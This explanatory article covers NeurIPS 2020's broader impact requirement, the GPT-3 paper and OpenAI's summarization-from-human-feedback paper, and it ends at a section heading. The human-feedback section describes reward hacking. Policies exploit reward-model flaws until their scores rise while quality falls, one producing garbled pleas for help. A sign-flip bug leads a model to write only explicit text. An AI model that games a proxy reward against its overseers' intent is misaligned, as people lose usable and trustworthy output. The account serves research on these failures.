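# NeurIPS 2020: broader impact statements, GPT-3, learning from human feedback and the Cooperative AI workshop

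## The conference and its broader impact requirement

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a yearly machine learning conference and one of the largest in its field. Researchers submit papers, other researchers review them without knowing who wrote them, and a small group of program chairs sets the year's rules and makes the final selection. The 34th edition ran from December 6 to 12, 2020. It was planned for Vancouver, but the pandemic forced the organizers to hold it entirely online for the first time. It had 22,011 participants, up from 13,000 the year before, according to the official fact sheet from NeurIPS (2020). Authors submitted 9,467 full papers, and the chairs accepted 1,898, about 20%. The conference has kept growing, and its main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from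 the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

The 2020 conference was also the first to require every author to discuss the consequences of their work for society, in a section called the broader impact statement. NeurIPS dropped the requirement a year later, so the 2020 papers are a one-time sample of how researchers in the field wrote about harm when their main conference required it.

### The proposal behind the rule

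The idea dates from March 2018, when members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, posted a proposal online. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a reissue of that post, compares computing research to a medical literature that reports the benefits of treatments and never mentions side effects.

They wanted to fix this through peer review, because reviewers already decide which papers appear. A reviewer would require a paper to discuss all "reasonable" impacts, including harmful ones, and to cite sources. They also suggested a lenient first test of what is reasonable, which was that authors should address any harm that is relevant to their paper and has had heavy press coverage. For example, a paper that improves generated video would have to discuss how faked footage affects democratic debate, and a grant proposal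 to automate a common task would have to discuss the people who do that task for a living.

Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should publish even a paper that its authors and reviewers agree will do more harm than good. Employers and tenure committees would provide the check later by looking at a researcher's record of choosing such projects. For grant proposals likely to do net harm, however, they wanted reviewers to be very critical, since taxpayers would be funding research that harms them. NeurIPS adopted the disclosure part of the proposal and added a power to reject papers, which the proposal had not asked for.

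### Two documents that seemed to disagree

In the NeurIPS *Call For Papers* (2020), the program chairs required every paper to include a statement of its "potential broader impact". Authors had to cover ethical questions and the effects their research might later have on society, both good and bad. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit.

In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) allowed anyone whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have a foreseeable application, to write that a broader impact discussion was not applicable. The organizers supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" for these cases.

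Under the call, the chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for instance if its methods, applications or data "create or reinforce unfair bias" or have "a primary purpose of harm or injury". In the FAQ, however, the organizers answered "No" to the question of whether a paper could be rejected solely because of its broader impact section.

Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers first marked whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact (yes, no or partially). They then answered a separate question about whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns, and were told to rate the paper independently of that answer. A paper could therefore be rejected because the project was harmful, but not because its broader impact statement was badly written.

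That is coherent, but *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (Hullman, 2020) pointed out a gap. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who does not publish at NeurIPS, imagined a reviewer who notices a danger only because a candid impact statement describes it. The reviewer flags the paper and the ethics reviewers reject it, without anyone breaking the promise in the FAQ. An author who knows of a risk that reviewers are unlikely to spot is therefore slightly safer not mentioning it, even though the rule was supposed to make authors disclose this kind of private knowledge.

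### From a flag to a decision

A paper went to ethics review only if a reviewer flagged it, the area chair (who oversees the reviewers of a batch of papers) shared the concern, and its technical reviews were strong. These papers went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in areas such as AI policy and fairness. The original reviewers, the area chair, a senior area chair and the program chairs all took part in the assessment before any rejection.

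Thirteen papers reached this stage. According to the program chairs, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), the conference rejected four of them for ethical reasons and accepted seven on conditions. Some of the seven had to discuss risks and mitigations more clearly in the broader impact section, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset. The chairs gave no separate outcome for the remaining two. They also reported that about 9% of submissions had no broader impact statement, and that they rejected none for this reason. They enforced the requirement only for the final versions of accepted papers.

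The technology news site Synced (2020) reported that 8,186 papers went to reviewers, so the thirteen that reached the ethics pool were roughly one in 630. This is not an estimate of how many submissions had ethical problems, because flagged papers with weak technical reviews never got to the pool.

It is also hard to judge whether the four rejections were right. A writer on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity noted that an outsider could not tell which criteria had decided them. The papers might have breached professional ethics or rested on biased data, or they might have asked questions that the reviewers disliked.

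### What authors wrote

The fullest evidence comes from Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*. They extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings and matched each one to the paper's subject area and the authors' affiliations. The mean length was 169 words, about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest statements were "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3.

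To count the authors who had in effect declined to write anything, Ashurst and colleagues treated every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out. Of these, 45 were judgment calls, for example where authors called a statement inapplicable and then mentioned an application anyway. The differences between fields were large:

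| Primary subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

A quarter of theorists used the exemption, and the rest wrote something even though the organizers had told them they didn't have to. Within applications, the statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, compared with 223 in language papers, excluding GPT-3. That is a little surprising, given how much of the public worry at the time was about facial recognition.

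Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors emphasized positive impacts over negative ones. They counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" from a standard word database and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. For "strength" and "limitation", the averages were 1.3 and 0.6. They called the method a crude proxy. It misses benefits described without these synonyms, such as a claim that a technique could help hospitals, so the true lean toward the positive may be stronger. The dataset also leaves out the roughly 7,500 submissions that did not appear in the proceedings.

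Word counts reveal little about content, so Priyanka Nanayakkara, Hullman and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and coded them by theme. Bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment and interpretability in 10% each, and labor in 6%. Some authors left out negative consequences or denied any existed, and some discussed only the effect on their own technical field. Coding by hand catches such evasions, which word counts miss, but it requires a smaller sample and relies more on the coders' judgment.

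For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) ran an anonymous online survey and got 50 responses, 74% of them from people who had submitted to the conference. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and about 84% had written it with only their co-authors. One respondent wrote: "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." More than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored the statement, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it.

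These percentages come from about 37 submitters who answered a survey circulated on mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. People with strong feelings about the rule were probably more likely to respond, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The finding about time is easier to believe, since a median of 138 words is about what one would expect from an hour's work.

### The dispute

The argument became public and heated during the conference week. Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, objected on Twitter to rejections based on ethics review. "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" he asked, in a thread covered by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that critics like Domingos dismissed qualitative work because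 they lacked the skills for it, and that ethical assessment can be rigorous and generalize. The leaders of Domingos's former department objected to both his tone and his view. They wrote that potential harm does not necessarily cancel the value of a line of research, but that no researcher is exempt from considering it. Tensions were already high because Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, had left Google days before the conference after a conflict over a paper, and people disagreed about whether the company had fired her.

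Domingos made his case more fully in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), an opinion article in The Spectator Australia. He complained that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on its social goods and evils. This exaggerates the burden, since such a paper could often use the one-sentence exemption. His question about bias in the reviews is harder to dismiss. Chowdhury defended the possibility of rigorous ethical assessment in general, but Domingos was asking who checks these particular assessors. Published criteria and reasons for the four rejections would have answered him better than an appeal to method.

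He was also partly right that NeurIPS was an outlier. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the rule with older forms of oversight. Several conferences on computer networks already reserved the right to assess a paper's ethics, but they looked at harm to the people whose data or devices a study had used. University boards that approve research on human subjects have a similarly narrow remit, yet different boards still reach very different verdicts on similar cases. NeurIPS asked about future consequences, a much vaguer matter, and did so after the research was finished.

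Another objection was that machine learning researchers are the wrong people to write such statements. Roger Grosse, a researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, predicted that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues", as VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) reported. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, thought that leaving the matter to ethics specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She argued that AI research moves into products so quickly that researchers need to think about its uses early. Hecht and colleagues had argued that authors already speculate about the future whenever they promise benefits, so uncertainty cannot excuse them from mentioning harms.

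That reply exposes a double standard, but it does not make researchers competent to assess broader impacts. Prunkl and colleagues cite an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Applicants said in interviews afterward that they had felt "out of their depth". Those who did consider larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This suggests that technical researchers can do the task with help, which most of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents did not have.

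The requirement also gave authors extra work and no reward for doing it well. A respondent in the survey called the statement "one more burden" on overworked researchers. Hecht and colleagues had foreseen boilerplate and discouraged it, but considered even boilerplate better than silence. Abuhamad and Rheault suggested prizes for the best statements. Jessica Hullman (2024) returned to the problem in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. She proposed that authors discuss impacts in the related-work section by citing existing critical scholarship, because researchers already know how to survey literature and expect trouble if they miss something relevant. One commenter on the post replied that authors would simply copy the same few citations from paper to paper. The commenter also wanted a conference to test the requirement by exempting a random half of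 its papers and comparing the consequences a year later. None of the three studies of 2020 had such a comparison group, so they describe what authors wrote and thought but cannot show whether the requirement changed anyone's research.

The complaint about unclear standards has the most evidence. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors considered only immediate effects, some considered only effects on their own field, and others wrote about reproducibility instead. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, had told VentureBeat at the outset that norms would take shape over the next several conferences. This was a fair defense of a first attempt, but it depended on the conference repeating the requirement.

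### The checklist, the Code of Ethics and ICML

The 2021 program chairs replaced the mandatory section with a checklist. They had considered a survey of authors and a workshop held on the last day of the 2020 conference, where Hecht sat on a panel with the conference's ethics adviser, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist covered reproducibility and other research practices as well as impact, and one item read "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could now put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted toward the page limit. They got one extra page for this and other new requirements, though they could also use it for more experiments.

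NeurIPS continued and expanded ethics review after 2020. For 2022 the organizers invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers and described the process as a way to inform authors, not to punish them, according to a retrospective by NeurIPS (2022). They also released a provisional code of ethics that year and published the Code of Ethics itself in 2023. Reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022, or 4.37% of submissions, and 502 in 2023, or 3.77%, according to NeurIPS (2023). These figures count every flagged paper, so they are not comparable with the thirteen from 2020, when only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went forward.

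NeurIPS has kept this arrangement for its 2026 conference. NeurIPS (2026) makes the checklist mandatory and tells authors in its handbook that they need no section titled "broader impacts" but should still consider negative consequences. The Code of Ethics in the same handbook is far more specific than the 2020 call. In it, NeurIPS rules out research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, asks authors to consider surveillance, discrimination and environmental damage, and reserves the right to reject work that violates the code. Authors can now read the standards in advance, which partly answers Domingos's question.

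By early 2024, according to Hullman, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading venue, required a separate impact statement at the end of every paper, in wording close to that of the 2020 NeurIPS call. Authors with little to add could use a stock text, which states that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organizers warned authors to think before using it, since it would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper for ethics review.

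## The GPT-3 paper and its best paper award

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) won one of the conference's three best paper awards for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which also had the longest broader impact statement. They introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model ten times larger than any comparable one before it. They wanted to know whether a model of that size could do new tasks from a few examples, without training on those tasks.

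### Doing a task without training for it

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. These pieces are tokens, which in GPT-3 average about 0.7 of a word. During training, the model reads real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over N tokens, training reduces the loss

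L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens),

which is lower the better the model predicts. The same model can write, because a program can pick a likely next token, add it to the text and repeat.

In 2020, researchers usually turned such a model into a translator or a question-answering system by fine-tuning it, which meant changing its parameters by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues objected that every new task needs a new dataset. They also argued that a large model can pick up accidental patterns in a narrow dataset, which raise its test score but don't hold elsewhere. Their third objection was that people can do most language tasks after a short instruction or a couple of examples.

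They therefore kept GPT-3's parameters fixed and described the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. The table shows the difference for translation into French, using single words where the paper uses sentences. A slash marks a new line, and the right continuation is always "fromage".

| Method | Examples of the task | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Thousands or more, which change the parameters | cheese = |
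| Zero-shot | None | What is the French translation of cheese? |
| One-shot | One, in the prompt | sea = mer / cheese = |
| Few-shot | Usually 10 to 100, in the prompt | sea = mer / bread = pain / tree = arbre / … / cheese = |

The upper limit exists because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. For tasks about whole articles, far fewer examples fit.

### Eight models and four tests

To measure the effect of size, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The design was nearly the same as that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The team cut the Common Crawl data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by favoring pages that resembled edited writing and removing near-duplicates. Other web pages made up 22% of the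 training text, books 16% and English Wikipedia 3%. The team sampled more often from the sources it trusted more, so the models were trained on the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

The loss fell smoothly as training used more computing power. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks also rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt included examples. Results on individual benchmarks varied far more.

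On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with up to 64. The best fine-tuned system also scored 68.0%, but it could search 21 million documents for the answer, while GPT-3 relied only on its parameters. Accuracy rose steeply with model size, from 7% for the smallest model to 57.5% for the second largest. GPT-3 did less well on Natural Questions, a similar test, where it scored 29.9%, behind a fine-tuned model that scored 36.6% without searching any documents.

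SuperGLUE combines eight tests of language understanding. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per test. BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. GPT-3 scored 92% on a test of cause and effect, but its 49.4% on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences was no better than chance.

Few-shot GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found just 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, so GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers. Its mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also looked like errors in calculation. But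 it had not fully learned the procedure for addition, because its accuracy fell so much with each extra digit.

GPT-3 failed most clearly on Adversarial Natural Language Inference, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators selected questions that were hard for language models. Guessing gives about 33%, and GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds of the test. The smaller models scored at chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing sentences partly because it processes text only from left to right.

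"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also leaves open whether a model learns new skills from the examples in its prompt. A model cannot learn French from a page of examples, so translation examples must mostly help it identify which existing skill to use. Unscrambling words is more plausibly a skill it learns from the prompt. On the easier of two anagram tests, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 9% with no examples to 40% with many.

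Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous machine learning practitioner, doubted in *GPT-3 a disappointing paper* that any of this was useful. Nostalgebraist had usually got better results by spending a few days preparing a proper dataset, and on many tests the few-shot scores seemed to level off well below those of fine-tuned models. Commenters replied that abilities such as arithmetic had appeared suddenly at the largest size, so a flat curve was weak evidence about even larger models. One reported that a user had closed half the gap on the word-meaning test just by rewriting the prompt. Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings of that test without success, so a low few-shot score may reflect a bad prompt as well as a weak model. Later work supports this, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook updated since, describes how prompts that include intermediate reasoning steps help large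 models reason much better.

### Test questions in the training data

When a model is trained on a large part of the web, its training data may include the questions it is later tested on. Brown and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing training text that shared a run of 13 words with any test. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and by the time they found it, retraining would have cost too much.

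Instead, they estimated how much the overlap had inflated the scores. For each benchmark, they set aside every question that shared a run of typically 8 to 13 words with the training data and computed the score on the rest. The TriviaQA score barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.3%. The score on a test of physical common sense fell from 82.3% to 79.3%, and the score on the Winograd test, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 88.6% to 86.2%. They marked both of these results with an asterisk and dropped several benchmarks that were almost entirely in the training data.

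Many of the overlaps were harmless. In one reading test, the method flagged 94% of the questions, but the matching web pages contained only the passages, not the questions or answers.

This check could still miss inflated scores if the remaining questions were easier. Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely, because scores on most benchmarks hardly changed and the small models, which memorize less, showed similar shifts. Matching exact words also misses questions that appear online in different wording. Only about 17% of TriviaQA's questions overlapped, so easier remaining questions are unlikely to have hidden much inflation in its score, but reworded questions could still have inflated it.

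### The award and the reviews

The five-member award committee began with the 30 submissions that had the highest review scores, according to NeurIPS (2020). Two members read each submission, and the committee shortlisted nine. All five members then read and ranked the nine and met online to pick three winners. Their criteria included lasting value, new insight, rigor without overclaiming, reproducibility and an accurate description of the research's broader impact.

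They called GPT-3's few-shot performance "a very surprising result" and said its discussion of impact "may serve as an example to the NeurIPS community". The other winners were a paper by Andrea Celli and colleagues on how players in multi-step games can reach a coordinated equilibrium through simple learning rules, and one by Michał Dereziński and colleagues on how well a few columns of a large matrix can approximate the whole matrix.

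The reviewers were less united. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), one wrote "I would fight for this paper" and recommended it for the award. Another found the gains "not that surprising", given the extra data and computing power, and saw "a lack of scientific contributions". A third answered "No" on reproducibility because only a few large labs could afford to repeat the work, and complained that readers learned about the bug only in the appendix. In the meta-review explaining its decision to accept the paper, the conference conceded that "the contribution is largely engineering" but praised the experiments and analysis.

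The objection about reproducibility is hard to reconcile with the committee's own criteria. Brown and colleagues described their methods in detail, but almost nobody outside industry could check the main result by training another such model. The disagreement about surprise is easier to resolve. Researchers had already predicted that the loss would keep falling smoothly, but not which tasks a larger model could do.

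### The 4,337-word impact statement

GPT-3's broader impact statement was roughly 26 times as long as the average one. It alone raised the mean length for the 35 papers on natural language processing from 223 words to 340, according to Ashurst and colleagues.

The OpenAI team listed possible misuses of language models, such as misinformation, phishing and fraudulent essays, and also looked for evidence of misuse. They monitored online forums where people discuss malware and fraud, and found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no successful deployments. They also consulted professional threat analysts, who saw no noticeable change in the state-backed operations that might benefit from language models. The team concluded that the threat was not immediate. A disinformation bot that produced nonsense 1% of the time would still need a person to check its output, which limited how far an operation could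 grow. They expected this to change once models became more reliable and easier to steer.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" supported its concern about misinformation with an experiment. About 80 Americans per model read 25 short news articles under real headlines, roughly half written by people and half by the model. They correctly judged whether a person or GPT-3 had written an article 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a deliberately bad model, accuracy was 86%. A smaller test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52% for GPT-3. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so the experiment measured how well GPT-3 imitated a journalist's writing but not whether a quick search would expose its false claims.

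The bias tests used prompts such as "The detective was a". For 83% of 388 occupations, GPT-3 gave a higher probability to a male word than to a female one. The logarithm of the female-to-male probability ratio averaged −1.11 across occupations. If this is a natural logarithm, male words were typically about three times as likely, and more than eight times as likely when "competent" was added before the occupation (an average of −2.14). Adding "incompetent" left the average almost unchanged. In other tests, GPT-3 associated words such as "terrorism" more with Islam than with other religions, and five of seven models used the most negative vocabulary for Black people. The team acknowledged that the vocabulary measure is crude, because an accurate passage about slavery also contains many negative words.

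The energy section was the thinnest. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 needed 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about a hundred times as many as a model of GPT-2's size. The team estimated that generating 100 pages of text used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. They gave no energy figure for training, where energy use was most controversial.

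This work was possible because OpenAI assigned people to it. Six of the paper's 31 authors worked on the fairness analysis, the threat analysis, the human experiments or the editing of the policy sections, according to its list of contributions. The news experiments alone recruited 878 people at $12 each, or about $10,500 if all were paid. By contrast, most authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey had spent less than two hours on their statements.

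Other authors could copy parts of the statement. Anyone with access to a language model can run the occupation test in an afternoon, and a university group could afford a smaller reading experiment. But someone who proves a theorem about optimization has no model to test and no obvious group of criminals to monitor. The statement is a good template for papers that introduce a system people might soon use, but it was a less useful example for the whole community than the committee suggested.

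### The scores and forecasts in 2026

The scores now look very low. GPT-3 got about a quarter of four-digit additions right. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

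The forecasts of harm have a more mixed record. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarizes a large expert review, reports that criminals increasingly use generated text, audio and images for scams, fraud and extortion. This fits the prediction that better models would attract malicious users. People also still struggle to recognize machine-written text. In an experiment from the same review, cited by the news site Mugglehead, 77% of participants mistook ChatGPT's writing for a person's. Yet the experts found little evidence so far that AI content manipulates people at scale, the danger that the GPT-3 paper's news experiment seemed to suggest. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that they also discussed possible effects on the labor market, which the OpenAI team did not examine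 in 2020.

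## Training a summarization model on human feedback

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), another OpenAI paper at the conference, addresses the problem that the text models like GPT-3 rate most likely is often not the best text. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to write summaries that people prefer. In this method, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy (the model that writes the outputs) learns to get high scores from the reward model.

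At the time, researchers usually built a summarizer by fine-tuning a language model on human-written reference summaries. They graded its output with ROUGE, a score based on how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. Stiennon and colleagues objected to both steps. Fine-tuning makes a model imitate the bad references along with the good ones, and its loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a different choice of synonym. ROUGE has a similar flaw, since a summary that swaps two people's names still shares nearly all its words with the reference.

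### Backflips and smart copiers

The method came from robotics and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a skill that is hard to describe with a reward formula. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. After 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright. The method was practical because the person judged less than 1% of the robot's behavior, and a reward predictor trained on those choices scored the rest.

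The method also failed in some of the 2017 experiments. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For summarization, they collected 60,000 judgments in which a labeler picked the best of four summaries. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written references 96% of the time, a suspiciously high rate.

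The models were mostly "smart copiers", copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Copying keeps a summary truthful. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model fine-tuned on reference summaries. But labelers could also check for copying quickly, and some probably used it as a shortcut. The researchers and the labelers picked the same summary less than half the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time. The training had worked, but optimized for something the researchers did not want. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the labels, which was hard to control because they collected labels continuously during training.

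### From comparisons to a reward

Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, about two thirds of them on relationships. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on these summaries. The reward model and the policy began as copies of the resulting supervised models.

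Labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post. The summaries could come from the current policy, the supervised model, the original author or other sources. Before reading the post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. The team sent out the work in large batches, paid by the hour, answered questions in a shared chat room and fired the weakest labelers. It collected 64,832 comparisons.

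On a subset of comparisons that both groups judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. Across the reward model's whole training set, the team estimated that labelers and researchers would agree 73% of the time, so a researcher would have reversed roughly one label in four. Much of this disagreement came from hard choices rather than carelessness, since researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

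The reward model has an extra final layer that outputs a single number, its score for a summary. For each labeled pair, training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Here x is the post, r(x, y) is the score of summary y for that post, and log is the natural logarithm. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, much as a difference in chess ratings predicts who will win. (The version in the conference proceedings leaves out the minus sign by mistake.)

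For example, suppose the preferred summary scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. From the difference of 1.0, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first summary, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have changed the scores more. Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, the team shifted the scale so that the reference summaries had an average score of zero.

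Finally, the policy writes summaries of many posts and gets a reward for each:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)].

The first term is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y for post x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability for the original supervised model, which stays fixed. β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from that model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the second term is called the KL penalty.

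In another invented example, a summary scores 1.5, β is 0.05 and the log ratio is 10. The penalty is 0.5 and the reward is 1.0. A log ratio of 10 means the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the supervised model to write this summary. Over 40 tokens, that makes each token about 28% more likely on average. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy had an average log ratio of 14, also with a β of 0.05.

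An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses these rewards to update the policy. It makes the tokens of a summary more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. It also limits how much the policy can change at once. A separate network estimates the expected reward.

The KL penalty is used because the reward model was trained only on fairly normal summaries, so its scores for strange text are unreliable. The penalty also discourages the policy from settling on a single way of writing. Ziegler and colleagues had previously trained a model to write cheerful text without the penalty, and it produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

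However, the penalty cannot correct a wrong goal. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Labelers were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, still in natural language.

### Results on Reddit posts and news

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times larger to the references 43% of the time. This compares the two models indirectly, through the references, but the difference is large. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 70%.

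Part of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, which tend to cover more. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length statistically, the larger policy's figure fell to about 65%. They estimated that length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. Labelers also gave an overall score of 7 out of 7 to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of that supervised model's summaries. The policy's summaries overlapped with the posts slightly less than the supervised model's did, so it was not simply copying from them.

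Beating the reference summaries is less impressive than it sounds, because Reddit users wrote them quickly to sum up their own posts.

The team also tested the models on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without training them further. T5 in the table is an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on news summaries.

| Source of the news summary | Mean quality (1–7) | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|
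| 6.7B supervised model, trained on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| 6.7B feedback policy, trained on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| Human-written reference | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5 | 5.92 | 316 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The feedback policy's summaries were nearly as good as those of a same-size model trained on news, though they were little more than half as long. But copying the first three sentences of the article beat every model, and the human references too. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were originally highlights for people who could already see the headline. A summary on this dataset can therefore be nearly as good as the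 human reference without being very good, but the results are still good evidence that the training carried over to another kind of text.

### When a higher score means a worse summary

The reward model predicted human preferences fairly well. On pairs of news summaries, the larger version matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other. When the team reversed people's roles in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It did worse on edits that improved a summary by shortening it, scoring the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

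Training favors summaries that score well, so the policy tends to find such weaknesses. To measure this effect, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model and varied β, so that some could drift much further than others. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. The summaries improved with a little optimization. With more, the predicted quality kept rising while the real quality fell. This overoptimization eventually left the reward model's scores negatively correlated with people's preferences.

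For a post about a broken fridge, the worst policy generated "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by swearing and a plea for help. All eight of its samples in the paper's appendix end with a similar plea.

Another test suggests why. The team took posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added a pointless "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The smaller of the two final reward models scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time. Most of its training data came from forums where people do ask for advice, so it had probably learned to favor summaries that end with a question. The larger model usually scored the original summaries higher, but it was worse than the smaller one at penalizing a summary that consisted of the post's title repeated twice.

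ROUGE was even easier to overoptimize. The team generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest on a given measure. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked earlier with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE scores also matched labelers' preferences only about half the time, the rate expected by chance, when both summaries came from a model trained on human feedback.

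### Costs, reviews and the word "milestone"

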